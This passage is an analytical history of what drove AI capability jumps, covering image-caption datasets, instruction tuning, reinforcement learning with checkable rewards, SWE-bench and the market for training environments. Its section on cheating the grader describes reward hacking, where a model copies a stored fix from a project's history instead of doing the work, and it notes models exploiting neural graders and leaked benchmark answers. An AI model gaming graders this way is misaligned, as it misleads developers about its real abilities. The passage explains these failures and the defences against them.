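Common Crawl also contained links to images. Web pages often attach a short description to an image for people who can't see it, and LAION, a small German nonprofit, collected these links and descriptions in pairs from the crawl. It used OpenAI's CLIP, a program that scores how well a caption fits an image, to remove poor matches. LAION published 400 million pairs in August 2021 and 5.85 billion in March 2022. The largest comparable public collection before these had 12 million. As with the text, automatic filtering missed a good deal, and Baack cites an analysis that found a significant amount of offensive material in the 2021 set.

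Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, came out in August 2022, five months after the larger release. It is trained to predict the random noise added to pictures, using their captions as a guide. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In late 2021, Robin Rombach and colleagues in Munich had greatly reduced the computation this takes by working on a compressed version of the picture. A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, and the compressed version has 16,384, or 48 times fewer. Training took about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost roughly $600,000 at market prices.

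LAION's data is more plausibly a trigger than any of the text corpora. Rombach's group trained its first general text-to-image model on the 2021 release, and no other public dataset was close to its size. But OpenAI had shown its own image generator, DALL·E, in January 2021, using 250 million private image-text pairs, and a much better version in April 2022. The capability already existed in private, and LAION's release triggered a version that anyone could download. The short lag between the dataset and the model also makes the dataset look more influential than it was, because Stability AI, which paid for Stable Diffusion's training, was funding LAION as well.

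### Instruction and preference data

GPT-3 could do many things, but users had to word their prompts carefully. It might answer a question with a list of similar questions, since a web page could plausibly continue that way. OpenAI addressed this in InstructGPT, released in January 2022, with a small amount of data from about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these responses. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the PPO algorithm adjusted the model toward answers that this second network scored highly. The whole process took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

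People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Of the cases in this period, this one comes closest to holding other inputs fixed, because the underlying model was the same and the training method already existed. The new data determined when the improvement came, but it made the model's existing abilities easier to use and added little to them. Scores on SQuAD and several other benchmarks fell after the preference training, until OpenAI mixed some ordinary pretraining back in.

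In early 2023 other groups tried to get the same effect more cheaply by copying OpenAI's models. Stanford's Alpaca team started with 175 tasks written by people and spent less than $500 having an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more examples from them. The team then spent under $100 training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, released less than three weeks earlier, on those examples. In a small blind comparison, testers preferred Alpaca 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times. Vicuna, released at the end of March, was trained for around $300 on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Its developers used GPT-4 to grade the answers and estimated Vicuna's quality at about 90% of ChatGPT's.

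In May 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether smaller models could match ChatGPT by training on its output. They trained models of various sizes on increasing amounts of this data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the models closed little or none of the gap, and some scores got worse with more imitation data. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters had rewarded it. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

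LLaMA is therefore a more likely explanation than either dataset for when these chatbots appeared. Meta researchers reported similar evidence the same month. They fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

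## Checkable problems and the reasoning models, 2021–2025

In 2023, people who compared chatbots often preferred a confident answer to a correct one. Confidence matters less in a maths problem with a known answer, because a program can compare the model's final number with the right one. In 2024 and 2025 developers built a training method on such checks, and the share of problems that the best language models solved in a hard school competition rose from about a tenth to more than three quarters. Yet large collections of checkable problems had been public since 2021, so if they caused the jump, the effect took three years to appear.

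### Eight attempts at one problem

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and scores it 1 or 0. For a coding problem, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests.
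3. Training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.
4. The adjusted model goes on to other problems.

The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which judges each answer against the others in its group:

> push on an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

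The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A positive push makes the answer more probable, and a negative one less probable.

Suppose the problem is to find how many 40-seat buses a school needs for 130 pupils. The model makes eight attempts. Two end in 4, which is right, and six end in 3.25, because they stop after the division. With right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Training therefore gives each right answer a weight of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. This makes the model slightly more likely to round up the next time a problem requires it.

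| Right answers out of 8 | Push on each right answer | Push on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and every push is zero. So the model learns from a problem only if it solves it in some attempts and fails in others. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success in only about 8% of rounds, compared with 57% if it solves the problem 10% of the time. Rare success also kept DQN at zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

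The check covers only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 4 by bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. DeepSeek still graded with fixed rules rather than a neural network, because it had found that models learn to exploit neural graders during long training runs.

### From the MATH problems to DeepSeek-R1

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at Berkeley published MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. OpenAI published GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 primary-school word problems, the same year. Each has roughly 7,500 training problems. The best language model that Hendrycks's group tested solved about 7% of the MATH problems.

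Most of the parts of RLVR appeared soon afterwards. OpenAI had a model write 100 answers to each GSM8K problem and trained a second network to pick the best one. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google trained a small model on the solutions it had written that reached the right answer, but it still solved only about one GSM8K problem in ten. A few months later Google's Minerva, a much larger model with extra pretraining on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, used no reinforcement learning but solved half the MATH problems by taking a majority vote among many attempts.

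DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a model with 7 billion parameters. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five and InstructGPT, normally needs an extra network to estimate the model's expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers sampled for the same problem, which saves computation. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek at first applied GRPO only after fine-tuning the model on worked maths solutions. DeepSeekMath's score on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but not a jump.

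The jump came with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it easily and a guess almost never works. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, but published neither the algorithm nor the training problems.

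DeepSeek published a much fuller account four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and applied GRPO without showing it any human reasoning first. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in every step, for a total of 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate, marked parts.

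R1-Zero scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME before reinforcement learning and 77.9% after it, or 86.7% with a majority vote among 16 attempts. DeepSeek's first version of the paper gave the score after training as 71.0%, a figure that *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to stop partway, write "wait" and check an earlier step. DeepSeek had not programmed this behavior, but training reinforced it because answers in which the model corrected its mistakes were right more often.

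Part of the gain came from letting the model write longer answers. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and the score jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as the full version of o1, which scored 79.2%.

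The source of R1-Zero's problems is less clear. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model reasons, says only that they came from "unknown sources". The training run used about 333,000 problems, counting repeats, in 1.6 passes through the collection, so the collection was many times larger than MATH's 7,500 training problems. DeepSeek had therefore gathered or written many new problems, though of an old type.

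### Nearly the same loss, very different scores

The R1-Zero experiment shows a large gain after pretraining in one model. Figures that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026 show the same for models from two other companies. Readers need to know what pretraining loss is to understand these figures.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how much probability it gave to the token that actually did:

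> loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gives the right token a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gives it 90%. Developers average the loss over text held out of the training data, and a lower average is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this average as a measure of how well a model compresses text, because predictable text needs less storage. It is measured on the raw pretrained model, so reinforcement learning has no effect on it.

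Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published OpenAI's losses and suggested that developers use them to set common limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

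| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Whatever raised the score happened after pretraining.

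GPT-4.5 is a useful comparison because OpenAI had made it better at prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025. If Kaplan's figures are on the same scale, GPT-4.5 was a little more than a year ahead of GPT-4o and o3 in pretraining. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, so in this comparison reinforcement learning added about twice as many points as the better pretraining.

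Each company measures loss on its own data, and OpenAI's test data is code from its own codebase, so the two companies' losses can't be compared directly. A combined index also favours tasks with answers that a program can check, which is the kind of task RLVR trains models on. The reasoning models write much longer answers, so they use more computing on each question. The comparison shows that the gain came after pretraining, but it can't separate the effect of the problems from the effects of the algorithm and the extra computing.

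The jump is also hard to express in years. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 128.8 for GPT-4o in May 2024. At that rate, the 15.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 would have taken seven years. But the uncertainty range for GPT-4's score alone is 121 to 130, so the slow rate before o1 could be mostly noise. The longer record is more informative. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years that included the reasoning models as in the two years before. As with AlexNet, the jump also began a steeper trend. Epoch AI's best estimate for the turning point is April 2024, five months before o1 came out, so either the date is imprecise or something other than o1 had already begun to raise scores.

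### What one problem can do

The MATH and GSM8K training problems were three years old when o1 appeared, so they are unlikely triggers. Pretrained models may have only just become good enough to benefit from such problems, which would explain the delay. A weak model fails every attempt at a hard problem and gets no reward to learn from. A developer could therefore have had the right problems for years without being able to use them.

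In spring 2025, a group led from the University of Washington and Microsoft tested how many problems the training needs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single problem copied over and over. They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and five other collections of maths questions.

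| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on one geometry problem worked as well as training on all 1,209. Another problem, which asked for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail, came close even though its answer key gave 12.8 instead of the correct 12.7. Training on the sail problem alone took the MATH500 score to a peak of 74.0%, compared with 75.2% for all 1,209. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 58% of attempts and the key's 12.8 in only 6%. Each training step used 1,024 attempts, so 6% was enough successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues found both problems by first training on all 1,209 and looking for ones on which the model's success rate varied most. Most of the other problems they tried also raised the score by about 30 points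 or more, so the choice mattered less than it might seem.

The two least helpful problems tested fit the zero-pass-rate rule. One had a wrong answer in the key, which the model almost never gave, and raised the score by 18 points. The other was too hard and raised it by 9.

Those gains came from an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training that rewards the model for varying its output. Without it, a model that never succeeds should learn nothing. When Wang and colleagues removed the grading and kept only this bonus, the model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. With grading as well, the best result in the same set of experiments was about 75%, so around 70% of the improvement needed no information about which answers were right.

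The untrained model often failed to produce an answer. On one test problem it copied the question and then repeated the word "Highlight" until it reached its output limit. Wang and colleagues say that much of the gain, whether from training on one problem or the full set, came from fixing the output format. The 36% starting score therefore understated how much maths the model could do.

The entropy bonus also explains an apparent exception to the rule about 100% pass rates. Within 100 steps the model was solving its one training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Without the bonus, the gains on other problems mostly stopped around step 150. The bonus kept the model varying its solutions, so some could still be better or worse than others.

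*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen maths problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better than any natural one.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues got an even stranger result by giving rewards at random, regardless of whether an answer was right. In theory the effects of these rewards should cancel out, because good and bad answers are equally likely to be rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2, two model families from other developers, improved little or got worse.

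Shao's group attributed the result to clipping in GRPO, which keeps training stable by capping how far one step can change the probability of an answer. The cap acts unevenly, so with random rewards the model drifts toward whatever it already tends to write. This Qwen model tends to reason in the style of computer code, and its answers are more often right when it does.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama did so in 3.8%. On fresh problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also cautions that the training used a prompt format that the Qwen model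 handled badly at first, so its initial score was probably too low.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's answers are, and do not replace real rewards. The paper reports that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's. Another objection to Shao's account is that the drift from clipping is too small for a model to learn from, and that the gains depend on the model's strength. Some models outside the Qwen family also improved, which supports this objection.

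Memorised test questions cannot easily explain the most extreme version of the experiment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens, kept an instruction to solve the maths problem step by step, and set each reward by coin toss. After 500 training steps, a version of OLMo-2 improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real questions. The training contained no maths problems and no information about correct answers, so the ability must have been in the model beforehand. Qwen and Llama models showed a similar pattern.

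### Where this leaves the problem sets

These experiments make it unlikely that MATH or GSM8K triggered the reasoning models. If training on a single problem can match training on 1,209, a shortage of problems did not hold small models back. Their gains depended mostly on the pretrained model. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen maths models on a very large amount of mathematical text. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a general model, rose from 40.8% to only 43.2% on MATH500 after training on all 1,209 problems, and to 49.4% after training on two selected ones. Data may have mattered a great deal, but in pretraining, before reinforcement learning began.

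The claim that base models became good enough only in 2024 is harder to defend. Minerva solved half of the MATH problems in 2022 with majority voting, so Google had a model that could earn frequent rewards in reinforcement learning two years before o1. The trigger was probably the decision to try long reinforcement learning runs on a strong model and pay for them, rather than the problem sets. R1 appeared four months after o1, which suggests that other groups could move quickly once they knew the approach worked.

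The one-problem and random-reward results are also weaker on hard problems than on easy ones. On the 2024 AIME, Wang's small model went from 6.7% to 16.7% with the sail problem alone and to 18.8% with 1,209 problems, far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which the Qwen models could not have seen in pretraining. Correct rewards, a large base model and a long training run seem to matter more as problems get harder. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* points to the base model in particular, because DeepSeek's small models did better when they learned from R1's written solutions than when they went through the same reinforcement learning themselves.

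More training problems also help once a model has learned to use what it already knows. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a small model that had already learned from R1's solutions. Training on one problem raised its average score by 6.9 points, and training on sixteen raised it by 10.5. The gap between a few problems and the full set was wider than for the Qwen model without that earlier training. Epoch AI says OpenAI couldn't simply apply much more post-training to its frontier model GPT-4.5, partly because good post-training data takes time to design and collect.

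## Coding and office-work environments, 2023–2026

The maths problems used to train the reasoning models came with answer keys. Most paid work has no answer key, but software is a partial exception because programmers already write tests that check whether code works. In October 2023, a group led from Princeton turned a stock of these tests into a benchmark. A little over two years later, AI companies were paying up to $2,000 for a single task, and many of those tasks followed the same design.

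### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took their tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. A user reports a fault in a post called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and often adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The group turned this record into tasks in three steps:

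1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the Python language.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the tests without the fix and again with it, and threw out any case in which no test went from failing to passing.

That left 2,294 tasks, roughly one pull request in forty. A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, on average 438,000 lines. It writes a change, and a program applies it and runs the tests. The model passes only if the fault is gone and the older tests still pass. The programmers' fixes touched 33 lines on average.

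Claude 2, the best model in the first trial, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. The scores were low partly because of the setup. The models of 2023 couldn't take in a whole project, so a keyword search chose which files to show them, and at one typical setting it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. When the researchers gave it exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

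The group also released 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects. These came without runnable copies of the software, so a model could only imitate the human fixes. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on them solved 0.70% of the tasks, so the training data produced no jump in capability.

### The climb to 80%

Some of the original tasks were ambiguous or impossible, so in August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that software engineers had checked by hand. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, collected the scores of commercial models to compare with their own:

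| Model | Date | Share of Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 23.0% to 38.8% |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 49.0% to 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 58.2% to 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 80.0% |

The ranges come from differences in the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. GPT-4o solved 23.0% of the tasks with one such program and 38.8% with another, so better software accounts for part of the rise in scores.

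The top score on SWE-bench Verified then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Many of the tests checked for details that were not in the issue. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other function name failed.

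Answers had also leaked into training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. Leakage probably matters less for the early gains. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models performed about as well on tasks from before 2023 as on later ones, which suggests that memorization did not help much then.

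The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were nearly impossible to solve by honest means. If so, a model that solved every sound task would score about 84%, and the gaps between the leading models of late 2025 are weak evidence of which was better. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it had earlier put the error rate at only 5–10%.

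### Open training sets

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., December 2024) introduced the first public training environment to combine real GitHub tasks with working software. It contained 2,438 tasks. Claude 3.6 Sonnet was already solving about half of SWE-bench Verified by then, so public environments can't have triggered the rise in scores. They did let researchers measure how much training on such tasks improves a model of fixed size.

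The groups all used much the same training method. They had a strong model attempt the tasks, then trained a smaller open model to imitate the transcripts of attempts that passed the tests. They made the tasks in different ways. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours getting old versions of 11 projects to run. Jain and colleagues worked from individual code changes in a project's history and had a model write the problem description and any missing tests. Yang and colleagues deliberately broke working projects and kept each bug that made a test fail, which gave them 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

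All three trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with these scores on Verified:

| Model size | Before training | SWE-Gym | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1.8% | 10.6% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% | 16.4% | 26.8% | – |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | 20.6% | 34.4% | 40.2% |

These are big gains at a fixed size, but the 32-billion-parameter models in the last three columns also learned from different numbers of transcripts (491, 3,321 and 5,016 respectively), and the SWE-smith transcripts came from a newer Claude. When Yang and colleagues trained on only 500 transcripts from older models, SWE-smith's lead over R2E-Gym shrank to 0.7 points, while its lead over SWE-Gym was still 8.2 points. Jain and colleagues found that extra transcripts helped less and less, and the 14-billion-parameter model started to level off at about 800.

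Zhao and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They used AI agents to build 100,000 tasks from 5,200 projects, then trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same procedure on three collections of tasks. The model solved 22.0% of Verified before this training, 54.8% after training with SWE-Gym, 54.6% with SWE-smith and 64.0% with the new tasks. The new collection added about nine points over the old ones, but it also supplied a great many transcripts, so the gain reflects both quantity and quality.

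SWE-Gym's result in this test is more surprising. Training with its tasks had added 13.6 points in 2024, and it added 32.8 points fourteen months later. The tasks were the same, but both the model trained on them and the model supplying the transcripts, DeepSeek-V3.2, were newer. This suggests that an environment's value depends heavily on the models available when someone uses it, as with the maths problems that had existed for three years before o1.

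Some of the gain had little to do with programming skill. Pan and colleagues' largest model got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4% of the Verified tasks before training, and less often afterward. A model trained on its own successes in the same setup did not improve. The open datasets mostly passed on an ability that commercial models already had.

### What laboratories pay for

The commercial models learned from private tasks, and most of what outsiders know about those tasks comes from people in the industry. In January 2026, Barber and Denain published accounts from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. A coding environment often holds just one task, but a copied website can support hundreds. For example, an imitation of Airbnb with invented listings can be used for tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city on certain dates.

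| Item | Price reported |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

SWE-smith's tasks cost about three cents each. They are mostly small bugs in public code that already had tests, whereas the laboratories often pay specialists to devise realistic tasks and reliable graders. Training on a task also costs money. Mechanize, which sells coding environments, estimates that it takes about $2,400 of compute per task. Mechanize has a commercial interest in justifying expensive tasks, but if the figure is roughly right, a cheap and faulty task wastes more than its purchase price.

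In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. That budget is still small compared with spending on compute, since OpenAI's research computing is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They estimate that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, which at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars. The larger businesses are contractors that supply experts to write and grade tasks. By their estimates, Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of the company, and Surge was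 approaching $1 billion a year by January 2026. These figures include ordinary data labelling, so they overstate the market for environments.

Investors were still adding money that summer. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports on a start-up that simulates whole firms, including their code, support tickets, email and chat threads. Its backers included individual employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

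Coding environments are in the greatest demand, and Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying failed start-ups just for their private code. Owning this code lets a laboratory run the SWE-bench steps on material that no rival has. One public project that automated those steps produced 21,336 tasks from 450,000 pull requests. Barber and Denain's interviewees also expected rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

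Buyers care about difficulty as well as subject. In addition to a minimum success rate of about 2–3%, one interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model passes 30% of the time, 5% of the time and never, because the impossible ones become learnable as training continues. Once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, the laboratory might replace it with a harder one.

### Cheating the grader

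Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the work. In a GitHub task, the project's stored history may include the fix the model is supposed to write, and the model can retrieve it with a single command. If one attempt in 64 copies the fix and the other 63 fail honestly, the GRPO formula gives the cheating attempt a weight of +7.9 and each honest failure −0.13, so training favours cheating most strongly when the task is hard. Zhao and colleagues run a script that deletes the later history before each attempt. Epoch AI does the same when it tests models, and also switches off internet access.

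Bad graders also do harm by rejecting correct work. If the test that required the name "get_annotation" were used in training, it would penalize every correct fix that used a different name and reward lucky guesses. Four doctoral students checked 100 of Zhao and colleagues' tasks and found 94 sound. If the sample is typical, about 6,000 of the 100,000 tasks are faulty, even though the builders took unusual care.

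People have to find these faults, and the interviewees described quality control as the main limit on how fast the trade can grow. Experts are fairly easy to hire, but it is harder to find managers who can check their work and make sure they aren't pasting in a chatbot's answers. One laboratory researcher said that many copied websites are too buggy to use for training. On this account, growth is limited by the supply of sound tasks, and the total number of tasks is a poor guide to that supply.

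### Did purchased environments lift particular models?

Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased environments played a huge part in the improvement of two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, and they think Surge sells to both companies. This is informed opinion but weak evidence of cause, because they give no contract dates and don't compare either model with and without the purchased tasks. They also say that new skill with slides and spreadsheets comes directly from more reinforcement learning. That is plausible, since practicing a kind of task usually improves performance on it, but a company could have built the practice tasks itself instead of buying them.

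Companies can also get training tasks without buying them. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues is firmer evidence that good tasks generally raise scores, but it can't show what raised Moonshot's or Z.ai's scores. To find out, a company would have to train the same model with and without the purchased tasks and publish the difference in scores.

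### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-measured recent jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 but released only to selected companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to the online discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview*, it solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The score is hard to interpret because, if OpenAI's audit was right about the 82 flawed tasks, Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of them. It may have memorized the fixes or guessed the hidden requirements, or the audit may have been too strict.

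Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide, because it draws on many benchmarks. Anthropic fitted a straight line through eight earlier Claude models, the last of them Opus 4.6, and found a gain of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line:

> 5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

An outside analyst got 8.6 months from the same release. Anthropic had measured how sharply the trend bent by fitting one line up to a chosen model and another after it. With the bend placed at Opus 4.6, the yearly gain rose from 15.7 points to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The analyst multiplied that factor by the two months between the two models.

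The two results differ for two reasons, and five months is the sounder estimate. First, the 8.6 months includes the two months that passed anyway, so the comparable lead over the trend is 6.6 months. Second, the second slope depends almost entirely on one new model. At 67.4 points a year, two months would bring 11 points, but the analyst read a rise of only about eight from Anthropic's graph. If the bend is placed one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the speed-up falls from 4.28 times to 1.86 times.

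Even that figure is imprecise. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later, the jump would have been a month smaller. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of Anthropic's method, most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain.

In the system card, its report on pre-release tests, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers. It says it interviewed the people involved to check that AI models had given little help. It withholds the details and admits that this is the part of its case it can least support in public. An "advance" could be a training method, a way of using data or a new kind of environment, so outsiders can't tell from this statement which input was responsible.

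The staff who answered Anthropic's survey thought that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic still thinks AI was not already speeding up AI research, partly because the model could not have helped to build itself. Research also needs compute for experiments, so Anthropic estimates that a fourfold gain in output less than doubles the pace of progress. Some outside commentators put the effect close to a doubling.

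Other commentators point to a larger pretraining run. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size, because Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was almost exactly on the old trend. Anthropic put Opus 4.7 one point above the trend, within the margin of error. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes a company chart in which Opus 4.7 beats its public rivals but not Mythos Preview. A new technique that worked at any model size should have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless it arrived too late. The same is true of a new stock of environments, which Anthropic could have used to train both models.

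Progress after Mythos Preview also looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting increase in pace. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June, it described the AI research abilities of Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, as on the expected trend. A larger model is therefore the best explanation for the jump, but the evidence is circumstantial. Claims about Mythos Preview's size relied on leaks and guesses about training compute, and making a larger model work well may have required the research that Anthropic is keeping secret.

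### Inputs without a release date

Anyone can calculate the lag between ImageNet and AlexNet because both dates are public. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Mythos Preview, because if new environments contributed, no one announced them. Laboratories pay a premium for exclusive tasks, and Barber and Denain report that laboratories are also building more tasks in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer, under an exclusive contract.

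Even a laboratory with full access to its own records might struggle to name the date when a new environment triggered a jump in capability. Tasks arrive continuously from many suppliers, and engineers discard them once they become too easy for models. OpenAI trains later models on websites it bought for earlier ones, and it also trains on transcripts of earlier practice. A skill that appears in one model may therefore come from environments bought for its predecessor.

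## Experiments that separate data from algorithms and computing power

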